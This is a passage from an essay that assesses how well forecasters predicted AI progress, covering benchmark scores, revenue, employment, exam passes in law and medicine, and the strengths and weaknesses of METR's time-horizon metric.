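These forecasters were nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one, so they did not generally underestimate scores. They did overestimate public concern, but they underestimated revenue by almost half, the opposite of what one would expect from Patel's summary. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But tripling the true figure, as the faster forecasters might have done, gives $19.2 billion, which is still much too low.

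Revenue is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. It shows that customers wanted AI enough to pay for it, but not that they got more done or needed fewer staff. Companies can buy subscriptions much faster than they can reorganize departments, so revenue could easily rise well before jobs change.

The respondents were mostly junior people in AI, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Respondents who expected this to happen later predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as the others. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take decades, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward it. Better predictions of benchmark scores would not settle the disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive.

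Other forecasts of AI have erred in both directions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

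Other forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, the progress they had expected in a year would take 16 months.

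AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) fits Patel's summary better. Of its five settled predictions, only the Math Olympiad gold medal was correct. The wrong ones include the arrival of AI agents in the workforce in 2025 and the end of radiology, where employment grew after software matched specialists on a test. But the site chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be extreme. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) is less selective and goes through one older scenario by Kokotajlo claim by claim. The scenario's technical forecasts mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't.

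Almost no precise forecasts about employment can be scored yet. The institute's panel predicted what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies would have a year or less of experience. That share fell from 15% in 2023 to 7% by late 2025, and the median expert expected it to stay near 7% until 2040. Some panelists blamed AI for the low level, and others blamed the wider economy.

The evidence therefore supports only part of the claim. Many forecasters badly underestimated scores between 2021 and 2025, though well-informed ones have since come closer. The overestimates of AI's effects come mainly from a few bold public statements, and the clearest economic forecast was too low.

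One proposed remedy is to give more weight to forecasters with good short-term records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking which kinds of forecaster do best on near-term questions, partly for this purpose. In the institute's tournament, however, short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risks. Counting only the most accurate participants would barely have changed the long-term forecast.

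### Law and medicine since the first passes

The table shows what followed the exam passes in two professions. The dates are for language models, and earlier cases may exist. A question mark means the date is undetermined, so the step may already have happened.

| Step | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| First exam pass | March 2023 (GPT-4) | By 2023 (GPT-4) |
| First trial showing better work | Summer 2023 for speed; a trial published in 2026 for quality | January to April 2025 (fewer errors at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya) |
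| First approved use without a professional in each case | ? | ? |
| First measured job loss | None in US totals through 2024 | None in US totals through 2024 |

A developer can produce an exam pass alone, but each later step also depends on professionals, regulators or clients.

The number of lawyers' jobs rose slightly in the year after GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023, so anyone who took the pass as a sign that law firms would start cutting lawyers within that year was wrong. GPT-4 had barely improved the quality of law students' drafting, which gave firms little reason to think it could replace a lawyer.

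Years of exam progress with little practical effect can come just before a large change, so a pass that changed little doesn't show that the next model won't matter. Suppose a piece of legal work has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time almost never completes the work correctly. At 80% it succeeds about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰), and at 95% about 36%. The improvement from 60% to 80% looks large on an exam but is almost no use to a client, while the smaller improvement from 80% to 95% produces a usable draft about one time in three.

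Anyone who gave up on legal AI after GPT-4's results in the trials with law students would have missed the significant gains in quality that students made with newer tools. There was a similar delay in hacking, where AI systems did well in contests in 2025 but attacks rose markedly only in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's time horizon

METR tries to measure AI progress in a more meaningful unit than a percentage. Its metric, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. Suppose a model completes 90% of the software tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, 50% of those that take four hours, and 20% of those that take 16 hours. Its time horizon is four hours, even if the model itself needs only minutes to complete a four-hour task.

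Forecasters have underestimated this measure too. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel to predict the length of tasks the best model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, forecast the 50% horizon. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already looked clearly too low by early March.

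The time horizon avoids some problems with exams. It has no maximum score, so researchers can prevent saturation by adding longer tasks. It also has no pass mark that people could mistake for a license to practice.

But success half the time is far below what most employers would accept. In a simple model where a system is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% time horizon. With a horizon of ten hours, it could complete tasks of about 3.2 hours 80% of the time, but only 44-minute tasks 95% of the time and nine-minute tasks 99% of the time. Real systems won't follow this formula exactly, but a system reported to have a ten-hour horizon could be one that an employer would trust to work alone for only a few minutes.

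Measuring tasks by how long they take humans is also a problem, because the result depends on whom the researchers time. A bug might take a newcomer eight hours and the programmer who wrote the code two, so fixing it could count as an eight-hour or a two-hour task. Familiarity with the code also affects how useful AI is at work. In METR's own trial in early 2025, developers who knew their code well took longer with AI than without it.

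Outside software, the time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of how hard it is for AI, since longer freelance projects were no harder for models on the Remote Labor Index. A law firm therefore can't use a time horizon measured on code to decide which legal tasks to hand over to AI.

The time horizon isn't independent of exams either. Ho and colleagues found that models' scores on GPQA Diamond alone predict it fairly well. That makes it mostly another way to rank models, though in a unit people can picture.

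The panel also predicted when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. A programmer's eight-hour day also includes work outside such tasks, such as finding out what to build and discussing it with colleagues. And if a company gave such a model one eight-hour task every weekday, the model would complete all five in only about one week in three (0.8⁵).
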